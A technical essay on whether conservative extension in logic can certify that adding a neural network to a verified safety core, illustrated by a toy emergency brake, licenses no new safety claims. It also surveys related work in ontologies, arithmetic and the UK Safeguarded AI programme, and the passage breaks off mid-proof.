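# Conservative extension as a safety certificate for learned components

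## The question and a braking example

In mathematical logic, a conservative extension of a theory is a larger theory that adds new words but proves nothing in the old words that the smaller theory could not already prove. Logicians rely on the idea when they add convenient new concepts to a theory and want to be sure they have not also added new facts about the old subject.

Engineers meet a similar problem when they add a neural network to a system whose other parts they have proved safe. The proofs don't cover the network, which comes with training data and test scores instead. Suppose the engineers write the proved part as a logical theory and describe the network in the same language. The network then extends that theory, and they can ask whether the extension is conservative. If it is, evidence of this that a small program could check would be an unusual safety certificate, because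 it would show that adding the network lets nobody derive a new safety claim. The question is how much such a certificate would be worth.

### Theories, proofs and models

A theory's vocabulary is the set of non-logical symbols it uses, such as "distance" or "clear". Words like "and", "not" and "if ... then" belong to the logic and are available in every theory. Formulas are statements built from both kinds of symbols and precise enough for a machine to read. Axioms are the formulas a theory starts from. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A theory consists of its axioms and everything provable from them.

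Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, describe current AI provers as a loop in which a statistical part proposes a candidate proof and a deductive part checks it mechanically, within a number of steps known in advance. The verdict does not depend on where the candidate came from, so nobody has to trust the proposer. Kang and Kim set two conditions on the theory used for the proof. It must be fixed before the statement to prove is chosen, since otherwise the axioms could be tailored to the conclusion. It must also be consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every formula. Consistency is a particular concern when adding axioms to a safety theory. If the new axioms contradict the existing theory, the enlarged theory proves both that the road is clear and that it is not.

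In logic, a model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. Informally, it is a situation that the theory allows. (In AI, the word usually means a trained network, but this section uses the logical sense.) A provable formula is true in every model of the theory, so a single model in which a formula is false shows that the theory does not prove it.

A definition is an axiom that fixes a new symbol entirely in terms of old ones. For example, given a symbol for distance, we might define "far" as a distance of at least 50.

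### Why add a learned part to a verified core

The safety core of a system is the part that engineers have verified, written here as a theory. One example is seL4, a verified microkernel (the small central part of an operating system), which Ammann cites in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a UK research programme on formal guarantees. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components of this kind withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Ammann also notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. An engineering team that has completed a set of proofs would rather not redo them each time somebody changes a component.

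*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses an automated emergency brake as its running example. The brake senses its surroundings through machine learning and overrides the driver when necessary. No one can write down in advance every condition the car will meet, and its sensors are noisy and incomplete. For example, lens flare distorts a video image, and a manhole cover can produce a spurious radar reflection. Inputs like these are often the reason for using machine learning, but the learned component adds uncertainty of its own.

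Rueß and Burton argue that older safety engineering does not carry over because it relied on a human to fall back on, on behaviour regular enough to test, and on a well-defined operating context. An emergency brake, for example, has to act faster than any human could. Let S be a set of known safe states, and let EB(S) be the states that emergency braking leads to from S. For Rueß and Burton, showing that the brake is safe means proving EB(S) ⊆ S, so that braking never takes the car out of the safe set. One can imagine proving this once for a hand-written braking rule, but it is harder for a car whose perception network changes with every round of training.

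*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a highway car with a neural controller avoids collisions with neighbouring cars over an infinite time horizon, so the guarantee holds for a trip of any length. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computation with physical motion. This result concerns the car's behaviour, whereas conservativity concerns the narrower question of whether the axioms describing the network leave the core's set of provable safety claims unchanged.

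In ordinary logic, adding axioms never destroys a proof, so every theorem of the core remains a theorem after the network is added. On paper, then, an addition can do harm only by proving too much, for instance by proving "the road is clear" where the core alone would have proved nothing.

### The core, the network and two new axioms

The example used from here on is a toy version of the emergency brake, small enough to check by hand. Its safety core is a theory T with four symbols of its own. The number d is the true distance to the nearest obstacle, in metres, say. The number s is a sensor reading. *Clear* and *Go* are propositions, each either true or false: that the road ahead is clear, and that the car carries on without braking. Besides ordinary arithmetic, the axioms of T include these:

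- d ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ s ≤ 10
- Clear ↔ d ≥ 20 (the road is clear exactly when the obstacle is at least 20 away)
- Go → Clear (if the car goes, the road is clear)

Suppose Go. The last axiom gives Clear, and the one before it then gives d ≥ 20. So T proves Go → d ≥ 20. Equivalently, the car does not go when an obstacle is closer than 20, which is the safety property we want from a brake.

T has many models. In one, d = 35, s = 7, and both Clear and Go are true. Changing Go to false gives another, since no axiom requires the car to move when it is allowed to. In a third, d = 5, s = 9, and both Clear and Go are false. The four axioms don't relate s to d, so T allows a high reading with a close obstacle, even though one might expect the reading to rise with distance.

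The learned component is a network that turns the sensor reading into a score:

N(s) = ReLU(2s − 6) − ReLU(2s − 14), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a standard building block of neural networks. It passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with 0. N has two ReLUs, and its coefficients are chosen by hand to make the arithmetic easy. A real network might have millions of coefficients, and training would set them.

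| s | ReLU(2s − 6) | ReLU(2s − 14) | N(s) | N(s) ≥ 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | yes |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 8 | yes |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 | yes |
| 10 | 14 | 6 | 8 | yes |

The score N(s) stays at 0 up to s = 3 and then follows 2s − 6, reaching 4 at s = 5 and 8 at s = 7. At s = 7 the second unit switches on and cancels any further rise, so the score stays at 8 up to s = 10. Therefore N(s) ≥ 4 exactly when s ≥ 5.

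Two new axioms bring the network into the theory. The definition D introduces a symbol y for the network's output:

D: y = N(s)

The link rule L draws a conclusion in the safety vocabulary from that output:

L: y ≥ 4 → Clear

D describes what the network computes, and L describes what the designers take a high score to mean. Adding D to T gives one larger theory, and adding both D and L gives another. For each larger theory, we can ask whether it proves anything about d, s, Clear and Go that T does not. A less strict question is whether it proves anything new within a chosen set Γ of safety claims.

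### What "certificate" means in current work

The word "certificate" comes from computer science, where a certifying algorithm returns its answer along with enough information for a very simple program to check it. For example, a program might decide whether a set of towns can be split into two groups so that every road runs from one group to the other. If the answer is yes, the program also returns the two groups. If the answer is no, it returns a round trip with an odd number of roads, which makes any such split impossible. Either way, a reader can check the answer by hand without looking at the program.

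Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, applied this to advanced AI. The document is the founding thesis of the programme Ammann now directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and it has the same title as Ammann's document. The plan was to let black-box AI systems do the hard work of searching for proofs, and to trust only the checker. Dalrymple designed a "gatekeeper" around this plan. Some AI systems would help people build a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, with safety specifications attached. Others would search for proofs that a given neural controller meets those specifications, and the controller would be trained to be easier to verify. A backup controller, with stronger guarantees but weaker performance, would take over whenever verification of the main one failed. A typical property to certify was that if condition A holds now, the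 probability of B at a stated later time lies within certain bounds.

ARIA's *Funded projects* still describes proof certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a description of its world, satisfies its specification. A certificate of conservativity would instead be evidence that the theory T with the component added proves no safety claims that T alone doesn't. It would contain no probabilities and would describe the outside world only as much as T already does.

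ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would stop selecting a team for its machine-learning part, close to the application deadline. Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. Ammann reports that, as of May 2026, the £18 million meant for fine-tuning AI systems has gone to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers looks less likely than it did, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient, with cybersecurity as its first application.

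Certificates have since taken on a larger role. Ammann uses the word for any evidence that a system meets its specification, including "neural certificates", which are mathematical objects that a computer learns by training. Their existence implies the desired property, and they are far easier to check than to find. Ammann cautions that as the search for proofs scales up, what people have to trust shrinks to the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans must audit with care. The same caution applies to the braking example, because a checker cannot determine whether 20 metres is enough.

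### Nearest relatives

Searches of arXiv and the web up to November 2026 found no published system that certifies a learned component under the name "conservative extension". The searches did not cover discussion forums or research that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, so such work may exist there. The ingredients for such a system are spread over several fields.

The concept and most of the theorems come from mathematical logic. Programming-language theory has its own version. A language's rules describe how a program moves from one step to the next, and a designer who adds new constructs wants old programs to run as before. *Structural Operational Semantics for True Concurrency* (2026) calls an enlarged set of rules an "operational conservative extension" when, roughly, it proves exactly the same steps for old programs as the original set. People who build ontologies, which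 are large formal dictionaries of a subject, use conservative extension to identify a part they can treat as a self-contained module.

The closest related work in AI concerns agent harnesses, the software around an AI agent that gives it tools, passes on its calls and enforces policies. In *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, Ji (2026) treats each loadable component of a harness as a small theory. Ji proves that loading a component leaves existing behaviour unchanged if the component shares no symbols with what is already running, loading it triggers no effects there, and its starting values always leave it at least one possible state. Every existing action then has the same possible results for the old facts, with or without the component.

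The components in Ji's work are hand-written laws, not trained networks. The logic also differs, because a new rule in Ji's causal theories can remove conclusions as well as add them. Preservation therefore also requires that no existing conclusions are lost, which ordinary logic guarantees.

A component can block a system even if it never changes the facts they share. In one of Ji's examples, a harness tracks only whether the task is done, and it loads a policy component whose only law forbids states in which the task is done. The component never sets that fact, but if the harness loads it after the task has finished, the system has no possible next state, because "done" violates the new law and nothing has caused "not done". Ji gives separate conditions for components that read existing facts, and the braking example would need similar ones, since D mentions s and L mentions Clear.

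Attala's thesis pursues the same practical goal without conservativity. It replaces a robot's conventional controller with a neural network and proves that the new system's behaviour differs from the old one's by at most a fixed amount ε. The case study is a Segway robot, and the proofs combine Isabelle, a general proof assistant, with Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. Like conservativity, this approach reuses what engineers know about the old system, but it allows a small difference in behaviour, whereas conservativity requires the provable claims to match exactly.

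Marabou also has a version that outputs proofs, which a trusted external program can check, so a bug in the verifier need not lead to a false guarantee. These proofs use a lot of memory and take a long time to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports an algorithm that removes unneeded steps and shrinks the proofs by an order of magnitude on several benchmarks.

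## No new provable safety claims

Let T₂ be a theory that keeps all the axioms of a theory T₁ and may add axioms and symbols. T₂ is a conservative extension of T₁ if T₁ proves every theorem of T₂ that uses only T₁'s symbols. For the emergency brake, T₁ is the core T, and T₂ is either T + D, which adds the definition of the network's output, or T + D + L, which also adds the link rule.

An engineer may care about only some of the formulas in the vocabulary of T₁. Let Γ be a set of such formulas. Then T₂ is Γ-conservative over T₁ if T₁ proves every formula in Γ that T₂ proves. If Γ contains every formula in the vocabulary of T₁, this is the same as the first definition. Removing formulas from Γ never makes this condition harder to meet.

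Logicians mostly use the second definition to study arithmetic. Kogure and Kurahashi (2025), in *Doubly partially conservative sentences*, state it for any two theories, even if neither contains the other, but only for sentences. A sentence is a formula whose variables all fall under a "for all" or a "there is". *Conservation theorems on semi-classical arithmetic* (2021) proves that the restriction to sentences makes no difference if Γ also contains, for each of its formulas, the sentence formed by putting "for all" in front. In the braking example, d and s name particular numbers, so the formulas below are all sentences.

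A conservative extension of a consistent theory is consistent. If T₂ were inconsistent, it would prove every formula, including some old formula φ and its negation. By conservativity, T₁ would prove both, so T₁ would be inconsistent too. For Γ-conservativity, the argument works only if Γ contains a formula that T₁ does not prove. If Γ contained only d ≥ 0, an inconsistent T₂ would still be Γ-conservative over T₁, because T₁ already proves d ≥ 0.

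### Adding the network, then the link rule

T + D is a conservative extension of T. If the last line φ of a proof in T + D does not mention y, replacing y by N(s) throughout gives a proof of φ in T. The axioms of T don't contain y, so they don't change. D becomes N(s) = N(s), which is true by logic alone. Every other step still follows from earlier lines by the same rule, and φ stays the same.

This argument holds whatever the coefficients of N are, so it applies to a network with random weights as well as to a well-trained one. It requires only that T's vocabulary can express N(s), as it can here with ordinary arithmetic. We can therefore certify T + D without examining the coefficients, and the certificate is no evidence of how good the network is.

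The link rule L, y ≥ 4 → Clear, changes the verdict. Replacing y by N(s) gives

N(s) ≥ 4 → Clear.

The score N(s) is at least 4 exactly when s ≥ 5, and Clear is equivalent to d ≥ 20. So T + D + L proves

s ≥ 5 → d ≥ 20.

T does not prove this, because T has a model in which s = 9 and d = 5. So T + D + L is not a conservative extension of T.

The new theorem is equivalent to d < 20 → s < 5, meaning that whenever an obstacle is closer than 20 metres, the sensor reads below 5. Nobody wrote an axiom about how the sensor responds to distance, but the link rule and the network's coefficients together imply this claim. It may well be true. The failed test means only that the verified core does not support the claim, so support must come from elsewhere.

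The same replacement shows that the network adds nothing further, since any formula without y that T + D + L proves already follows from T together with s ≥ 5 → d ≥ 20. T with this extra formula is what Jung, Koopmann and Knorr (2025) call a uniform interpolant of T + D + L. It uses only the old symbols and proves exactly the same formulas in them as T + D + L does. Their paper, *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation*, points out that T₂ is a conservative extension of T₁ exactly when T₁ is a uniform interpolant of T₂. One can therefore test an extension by eliminating the new symbols and comparing what remains with the core, although elimination is not always possible.

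Jung, Koopmann and Knorr also define the logical difference between two ontologies as the set of claims in a chosen vocabulary that one proves and the other doesn't. If this set isn't empty, it is infinite. For example, T + D + L also proves s ≥ 5 → d ≥ 19, s ≥ 6 → d ≥ 20 and so on. A useful report to an engineer would give the single formula that implies the rest.

### Choosing the safety claims

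Suppose the engineers decide that sensor readings are not a safety matter in themselves, and let Γ contain only formulas over {d, Clear, Go}. Then T + D + L is Γ-conservative. If T does not prove a formula in Γ, then T has a model in which that formula is false. In this model we can reinterpret s as 0, which T allows because no axiom connects s to the other symbols, and set y to N(0) = 0. D is then true, and so is L, because its condition y ≥ 4 fails. The formula doesn't mention s or y, so it is still false, and T + D + L does not prove it.

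This argument needs only one possible reading with a score below 4, so any network with such a reading passes the test, however wrong its other scores are. With this Γ, the certificate rules out only networks that score at least 4 for every s from 0 to 10, because T + D + L would then prove Clear outright. A network with the opposite link rule, y ≥ 4 → ¬Clear, would also pass by the same argument.

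Leaving s out of Γ restricts the vocabulary of the claims. One can instead keep all the symbols and restrict the form of the claims, or restrict both. The table gives the verdict on T + D + L for four choices of Γ.

| Formulas in Γ | Example of a new theorem in Γ | Γ-conservative? |
|---|---|---|
| All formulas over {d, s, Clear, Go} | s ≥ 5 → d ≥ 20 | no |
| All formulas over {d, Clear, Go} | none | yes |
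| Clear, Go, and comparisons of d or s with a fixed number, with no connectives | none | yes |
| The same, plus linear comparisons between d and s | d ≥ 4s − 20 | no |

In the third row, Γ contains both d and s but cannot express a connection between them. The fourth row allows a connection without "if ... then", such as d ≥ 4s − 20. This formula holds in every model of T + D + L, because the right-hand side is negative when s is below 5, and otherwise it is at most 20 while d is at least 20. The formula fails in the model of T with s = 9 and d = 5.

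In arithmetic, whether an extension counts as conservative can depend on the form of the sentences considered, even when the vocabulary stays the same. Roughly, a Π₁ sentence has the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check P for any given number, and a Σ₁ sentence has the form "some number has property P". Claims that something never happens are naturally written as Π₁ sentences. Let T be a consistent theory that contains ordinary arithmetic and has axioms that a computer can list. The sentence "T is inconsistent" is Σ₁, because it amounts to "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from T".

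In *A variety of partially conservative sentences*, Kogure and Kurahashi (2024) recall the logician Georg Kreisel's theorem that adding the sentence "T is inconsistent" to T yields no new Π₁ theorems. It usually does yield a new Σ₁ theorem, which is the added sentence itself. That sentence passes the Π₁ test even though it is false, since T is consistent.

Kogure and Kurahashi (2025) go further and construct, for any such T, a sentence such that both it and its negation are Γ-conservative over T, even when Γ contains every combination of Σ₁ sentences by "and", "or" and "not". One of the two must be false, so Γ-conservativity cannot serve as evidence that a new axiom is true.

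### When a sensor reading arrives

T + D + L passed for Γ over {d, Clear, Go}, but a single ordinary sensor reading can invalidate that certificate. When the car drives and the sensor reads 6, we add s = 6 as a new fact. Then y = N(6) = 6, so L gives Clear, which is in Γ. T with s = 6 does not prove Clear, because it still allows d = 5.

A standard theorem of logic explains why. For any sentence δ,

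T₂ + δ proves φ exactly when T₂ proves δ → φ.

So T + D + L already proved s = 6 → Clear before the car left the garage. This conditional was not in Γ, which contained only formulas without s.

The same theorem gives an exact condition for the certificate to be stable. Let Δ be the set of facts that might arrive, counting a combination of readings as one fact. Then T₂ + δ is Γ-conservative over T₁ + δ for every δ in Δ exactly when T₁ already proves every formula of the form δ → φ that T₂ proves, with δ in Δ and φ in Γ. If T₂ + δ proves φ, then T₂ proves δ → φ. By the condition, T₁ proves it too, so T₁ + δ proves φ. The converse works the same way. A certificate meant for use on the road must therefore cover these conditionals as well as the claims in Γ.

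If the possible facts in the braking example are s = a for each a from 0 to 10, the certificate fails for every reading of 5 or more. It still holds for the readings below 5, which are exactly those where the link rule has no effect.

New facts can also make the theory inconsistent. Suppose a second instrument measures the distance directly and reports d = 5 while s = 6. T allows this combination, but T + D + L derives Clear from the sensor reading and ¬Clear from the distance. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including Go. The earlier consistency result does not rule this out, because it applies to the theory before the readings arrive. To cover this case, Γ would have to contain "not both s = 6 and d = 5".

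Kogure and Kurahashi similarly note that, in arithmetic, a new axiom is Π₁-conservative over T exactly when it is consistent with T plus any set of Σ₁ sentences that is itself consistent with T. The negation of a Σ₁ sentence is equivalent to a Π₁ sentence, so the choice of Γ determines which later facts are guaranteed not to contradict the axiom.

Full conservativity avoids these problems when the fact δ is in the old vocabulary, because δ → φ is also in the old vocabulary. It does not cover facts in the new vocabulary. Suppose a log records the network's output as y = 6. Although T + D is a conservative extension of T, T + D together with y = 6 proves s = 6, because 6 is the only reading with a score of 6.

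Removing an axiom can also invalidate a certificate. Suppose the core included a sensor specification, s ≥ 5 → d ≥ 20. Then T + D + L would be a conservative extension, because the core would already prove everything that the link rule adds. If engineers later withdrew the specification, the extension would stop being conservative. Logicians call a new axiom hereditarily Γ-conservative if it is also Γ-conservative over every weaker theory that contains some fixed base. In Kogure and Kurahashi, the base is ordinary arithmetic. A certificate of this kind would remain valid after the removal of any axiom outside the base.

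### One vocabulary for data, another for queries

Ontology researchers met the problem of new facts arriving in databases, where the data change from day to day while the ontology's axioms stay fixed. *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses two vocabularies, **A** for the data and **Q** for the queries. A larger ontology is an (**A**, **Q**)-query conservative extension of a smaller one if, for any data written in **A**, every query written in **Q** gets the same answers from both.

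In one of their examples, the smaller ontology has two axioms: every PhD student has an adviser who is a professor, and if Mary advises John, then Mary is one of John's advisers. The larger ontology adds that nobody has more than one adviser. The data can include who is a PhD student and who advises whom, and the queries are limited to who is a professor. With no data, neither ontology implies that any named person is a professor. If the data include that John is a PhD student and that Mary advises him, the larger ontology implies that Mary is a professor, because John's only adviser must be one. The smaller ontology doesn't imply this, since John might have a second adviser who is the professor.

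The brake has the same structure, with s as the data vocabulary and {d, Clear, Go} as the query vocabulary. Requiring equal answers for all possible data is equivalent to the stability condition above, where the readings are the facts δ and the queries are the claims φ.

The definition must also specify whether to include data inconsistent with either ontology. Jung and colleagues consider only data consistent with both, and treat the version that includes inconsistent data as a separate, stricter notion. Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2016) include inconsistent data in their survey, *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*, and call the other choice "more brave". The stricter notion seems right for a safety certificate. The readings s = 6 and d = 5 are consistent with T but inconsistent with T + D + L, so the brave version would exclude this case, in which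 the larger theory proves Go only because of the contradiction.

### What the claims can express

The verdict also depends on the logic in which people write the claims. The survey by Botoeva and colleagues illustrates this with description logics, the family of languages in which people usually write ontologies. In their notation A ⊑ C means that every A is a C. The expression ∃r.B describes anything with an r-link to some B, ¬B describes anything that is not a B, ⊓ means "and", and ⊤ stands for anything at all. Consider two ontologies:

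- {A ⊑ ∃r.⊤}
- {A ⊑ ∃r.B ⊓ ∃r.¬B}

Here A means "car", r means "carries the sensor" and B means "radar". The first ontology requires every car to carry a sensor. The second requires every car to carry both a radar and a sensor that is not a radar, so it implies the first. The claims considered use only the vocabulary {A, r}, which leaves out "radar".

In the basic description logic ALC, which has no way of counting, the two ontologies prove exactly the same claims. Roughly, this is because giving each car exact duplicates of its sensors, in any situation the first ontology allows, doesn't change the truth of any ALC claim. If one copy is then labeled a radar and the other isn't, the new situation satisfies the second ontology, and every claim about cars and what they carry keeps its truth value.

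The language ALCQ adds expressions such as "at least two". In it the second ontology proves a claim that the first does not:

A ⊑ ≥2 r.⊤

This means that every car carries at least two sensors. The claim contains only the old symbols A and r, and only what the language can express has changed. If the first ontology had already required at least two sensors, the two ontologies would have agreed in ALCQ as well.

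Redundancy requirements often involve counting, so this gap could matter in practice. Suppose a team certifies a component against claims that cannot express counting, and later adds "at least two working sensors" to its specifications. The team would have to check the component again, even if neither the component nor the core had changed.

The survey gives another example besides counting. In the smaller ontology, every human eats something and everything vegetarian is healthy. The larger one adds that every human eats some food, and that any food that is a plant is vegetarian. "Food" is the only new word. The larger ontology then implies that a human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian. This is a new claim in ALC, but in the smaller language EL, which cannot express "only", the extension is conservative.

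A weak language of claims can also lack the conditionals that the stability condition needs. One of the survey's examples, with words in place of its letters, compares an empty ontology with one in which every robot carries a battery and no battery is certified. In ALC, the second ontology proves nothing new about "robot" and "certified". But if somebody adds the axiom that everything is certified to both ontologies, only the second implies that there are no robots, because any robot would need a battery that is both certified and not certified.

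The missing claim is "if everything is certified, there are no robots". ALC cannot express it because ALC describes an object only through the object's outgoing links and cannot make a claim conditional on a statement about the whole world. Botoeva and colleagues show that the problem disappears in four extensions of ALC that can express such conditionals. Their proof moves the new axiom into the "if" part of the claim, as the stability condition does with sensor readings. First-order logic contains every such conditional, so the problem arises there only if the engineers choose a Γ that leaves some out.

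### Blocking "safe" verdicts while allowing warnings

For a brake, a wrong "the road is clear" can cause a crash, whereas a wrong warning usually makes the trip slower and less comfortable (although needless hard braking has its own dangers). This difference suggests a one-sided Γ that contains claims such as s = 6 → Clear and s = 6 → d ≥ 20, but not s = 3 → ¬Go. An extension that passed could add warnings but not permissions. L would fail, because s = 6 → Clear is new.

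There is a precedent in ontology research, where the usual queries are positive, meaning they can test whether something is an A but not whether it isn't. The survey gives an example of two ontologies. One requires every A to have a link to something that is not an A, and the other only requires every A to have a link to something. They are not equivalent, but every positive query returns the same answers under both, whatever the data.

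Logical equivalence makes it harder to sort claims into verdicts and warnings by their wording. The claim "if the road is not clear, the sensor reads below 5" sounds like a remark about the sensor, but it is equivalent to s ≥ 5 → Clear. Equivalent formulas are provable from the same premises, so a Γ that blocks the second claim also blocks the first, and a team that permits the first as a harmless extra also permits the second.

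Now replace L with a rule that only warns:

W: y < 4 → ¬Go

With D, this proves s < 5 → ¬Go, so the car must stop when the reading is low. T does not prove that, since it allows the car to go with d = 35 and s = 3. Yet every formula over {d, s, Clear} that T + D + W proves is already provable in T. To see why, take a model of T in which some formula in these symbols is false, set y to N(s), and change Go to false. Every axiom of T remains true, because none requires the car to move. W is also true, and the formula is still false because d, s and Clear have not changed.

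This Γ contains the conditionals that stability requires, so the certificate for W still holds after any facts about d, s and Clear are added. Such facts also cannot lead to a new proof of Go, unless they already contradict T, because Go can always be false.

A warning about the road is less safe than a warning about the car's action. Consider

W′: y < 4 → ¬Clear

If the only facts that arrive are sensor readings, W′ adds no "safe" verdicts either. But if the second instrument reports d = 35 while s = 3, the readings are consistent with T, yet adding W′ produces a contradiction, from which the theory proves Go. W is consistent with both readings because the car can stay where it is. Only a record that the car went ahead despite the low reading would contradict W.

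## Every situation the core allows must stay possible

The definitions so far compare what two theories prove. We can also compare their models, which are the situations they allow. An expansion of a model keeps its objects and its interpretations of the old symbols, and adds interpretations of new ones. T₂ is a model-conservative extension of T₁ if every model of T₁ has an expansion that is a model of T₂. This means we can add the component to every situation the core allows without changing anything the core describes.

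*Modular Reuse of Ontologies* (Cuenca Grau, Horrocks and colleagues, 2008) also defines a version in which only a chosen set of symbols must keep its interpretation. D and the warning rule W (y < 4 → ¬Go) together pass this version for the symbols {d, s, Clear}, because we can always change Go to false. They fail the full version, because T allows the car to go with d = 35 and s = 3.

Botoeva and colleagues note that "conservative extension" has both a model-theoretic definition and one based on what the theories prove. Anyone who issues a certificate should therefore state which definition they checked.

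### From models to proofs

Model-conservativity implies proof-theoretic conservativity. Suppose T₂ proves a formula φ in the old vocabulary, and let M be any model of T₁. M has an expansion that is a model of T₂, so φ is true in that expansion. Since φ contains only old symbols, and the expansion interprets those as M does, φ is also true in M. Therefore φ is true in every model of T₁. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a first-order theory proves every formula that is true in all its models, so T₁ proves φ.

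In the braking example, the two tests give the same verdicts. Setting y to N(s) in any model of T makes D true, and no other value of y does, so every model of T has exactly one expansion to a model of T + D. T + D + L, however, excludes a situation that T allows. In the model of T with s = 6 and d = 5, D forces y = 6, so L requires Clear, but Clear is false because d is below 20.

The two tests had to give the same result in this example. Suppose an extension adds finitely many axioms, and each new symbol names a single object, as y names a number. The larger theory then proves that objects satisfying the new axioms exist, and this statement uses only old symbols. If the extension is conservative, the core proves the statement too, so every model of the core contains such objects. Naming them with the new symbols gives the expansion. The tests can therefore differ only if the extension has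 infinitely many axioms, or if a new symbol stands for a property, a relation or a function.

The expansion doesn't have to be unique. If the engineers knew only that 0 ≤ y ≤ 8, any number in that range would do.

### Proving nothing new while excluding the ordinary numbers

For a case where the notions differ, start with ordinary arithmetic, whose intended model consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Add a constant c and infinitely many axioms:

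c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, ...

This extension is conservative. A proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the new axioms. Let c > n be the one used with the largest number, and replace c by n + 1 throughout the proof. The new axioms become n + 1 > 0, n + 1 > 1 and so on up to n + 1 > n, all of which arithmetic proves. If the last line doesn't mention c, it stays the same, so arithmetic proves it without the new axioms.

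However, the extension is not model-conservative. In the intended model, which contains only the ordinary numbers, c would have to be some number m, and then the axiom c > m would be false.

Arithmetic also has non-standard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number, and c can name one of those. Łełyk and Wcisło (2017), in *Models of Positive Truth*, note that the two notions would coincide if we could enlarge a model, without changing the truth of any old formula, before interpreting the new symbols. The gap exists because an expansion can't add objects. A similar gap exists for truth predicates. *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020) describes a known theory of truth that proves no new arithmetical theorems, although only some models of arithmetic can be expanded to satisfy it.

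If the new symbol stands for a property, one axiom can be enough, at least when the language of claims is weak. Suppose the smaller ontology in the radar example from Botoeva and colleagues already requires at least two sensors per car. The larger one still requires a radar and a sensor that is not a radar. In ALCQ, which can express counts, both prove the same claims about cars and what they carry.

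Now suppose three cars share three sensors. The first car carries sensors *a* and *b*, the second carries *b* and *c*, and the third carries *c* and *a*. The smaller ontology allows this, but the larger one requires each car to have one radar and one sensor that isn't a radar. If *a* is a radar, *b* can't be, so *c* must be, and the third car has two radars. If *a* isn't a radar, the third car has none. The larger ontology therefore entails a new claim, that no three cars share three sensors in this way. First-order logic can express this claim, but ALCQ can't, because it has no way to state that two cars share a sensor.

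### What an engineer would notice

If an extension fails the proof-theoretic test, the engineers have a formula to examine, such as s ≥ 5 → d ≥ 20, and can check it by measuring the sensor. If it fails only the model test, it rules out a situation that the core allows, but no formula in the language of claims shows this.

If a real fleet shares its sensors in the way just described, the larger ontology is false of that fleet, whichever sensors we call radars. Its consequences about cars and what they carry are still reliable if they are in ALCQ, because they also follow from the smaller ontology, but its consequences about radars lack this support.

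Suppose the constant c is the number of steps a backup battery will last, and the supplier promises that c is more than 0, more than 1, more than 2 and so on. This specification passes the proof-theoretic test, since no new statement about numbers follows from it. But it implies that the battery will last a million steps, or any other number of steps, so no battery could meet it.

The proof-theoretic test is enough for a safety certificate if the only worry is that somebody might derive a new safety claim. The model-theoretic test matters when engineers also rely on claims about the component itself, or when they test the extended system on situations taken from the core.

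### Why the model version is robust, and why it is harder

The proof that model-conservativity implies the other kind assumed only that the truth of φ depends on the objects in the model and the interpretations of the symbols in φ, and on nothing else. This holds in every description logic mentioned above, in first-order logic, and in second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets and relations. A model-conservative extension therefore has no new consequences in any of these languages. The team that later adds "at least two working sensors" to its specifications would not need to check the component again.

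For ontologies, which have finitely many axioms, Botoeva and colleagues report that the converse also holds if the claims can be any second-order sentences. This is because we can join the new axioms with "and", replace each new symbol with a variable, and put "there is" in front for each variable. The resulting sentence contains only old symbols and is true in exactly those models that have an expansion. In the radar example, the sentence is "there is a set such that every car carries one sensor inside it and one outside it". In the braking example, it is just "there is a suitable number y". That sentence is first-order, which also explains why the two tests agreed there.

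This robustness makes the model version harder to establish, because one has to find an expansion for every model of the core, however large. Botoeva and colleagues give an ontology that makes the set B infinite, and a second one that gives every A its own B. If the As can be listed one after another, there are always enough Bs for each A to have its own. But the first ontology also has a model with as many As as there are real numbers, in which the Bs can still be listed. That model has no expansion, and checking only models whose objects can be listed would miss it.

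*Ontology Module Extraction via Datalog Reasoning* (2014) calls the model version "a very strong condition" and argues that the proof-theoretic version would usually suffice. No algorithm can decide the model version in general, even for EL, a language simple enough for ordinary reasoning to be fast.

In a particular case, though, the model version can be easier to prove. The single rule "set y to N(s)" works for every model of T, and the proof-theoretic result then follows without a separate proof.

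### Several components on one core

A real system will have more than one learned component. Let A₁ and A₂ be the axioms that two components add to T. Suppose that T + A₁ and T + A₂ are each conservative over T, and that A₁ and A₂ share no symbols except those of T. Then, in first-order logic, T + A₁ + A₂ is also conservative over T.

The proof uses a theorem that William Craig published in 1957. If an implication φ → ψ is true by logic alone, there is a formula θ, called an interpolant, such that φ → θ and θ → ψ are also true by logic alone and θ contains only symbols that occur in both φ and ψ. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) gives an example in which φ is "there is a cat, and all cats are big and green" and ψ is "something big is a cat or a dog". "Something big is a cat" is an interpolant. It omits "green", which occurs only in φ, and "dog", which occurs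 only in ψ.

Now suppose T + A₁ + A₂ proves a formula φ in the core vocabulary. The proof uses finitely many axioms. Let α join those from T and A₁ with "and", and let β do the same for those from A₂. Then

α → (β → φ)

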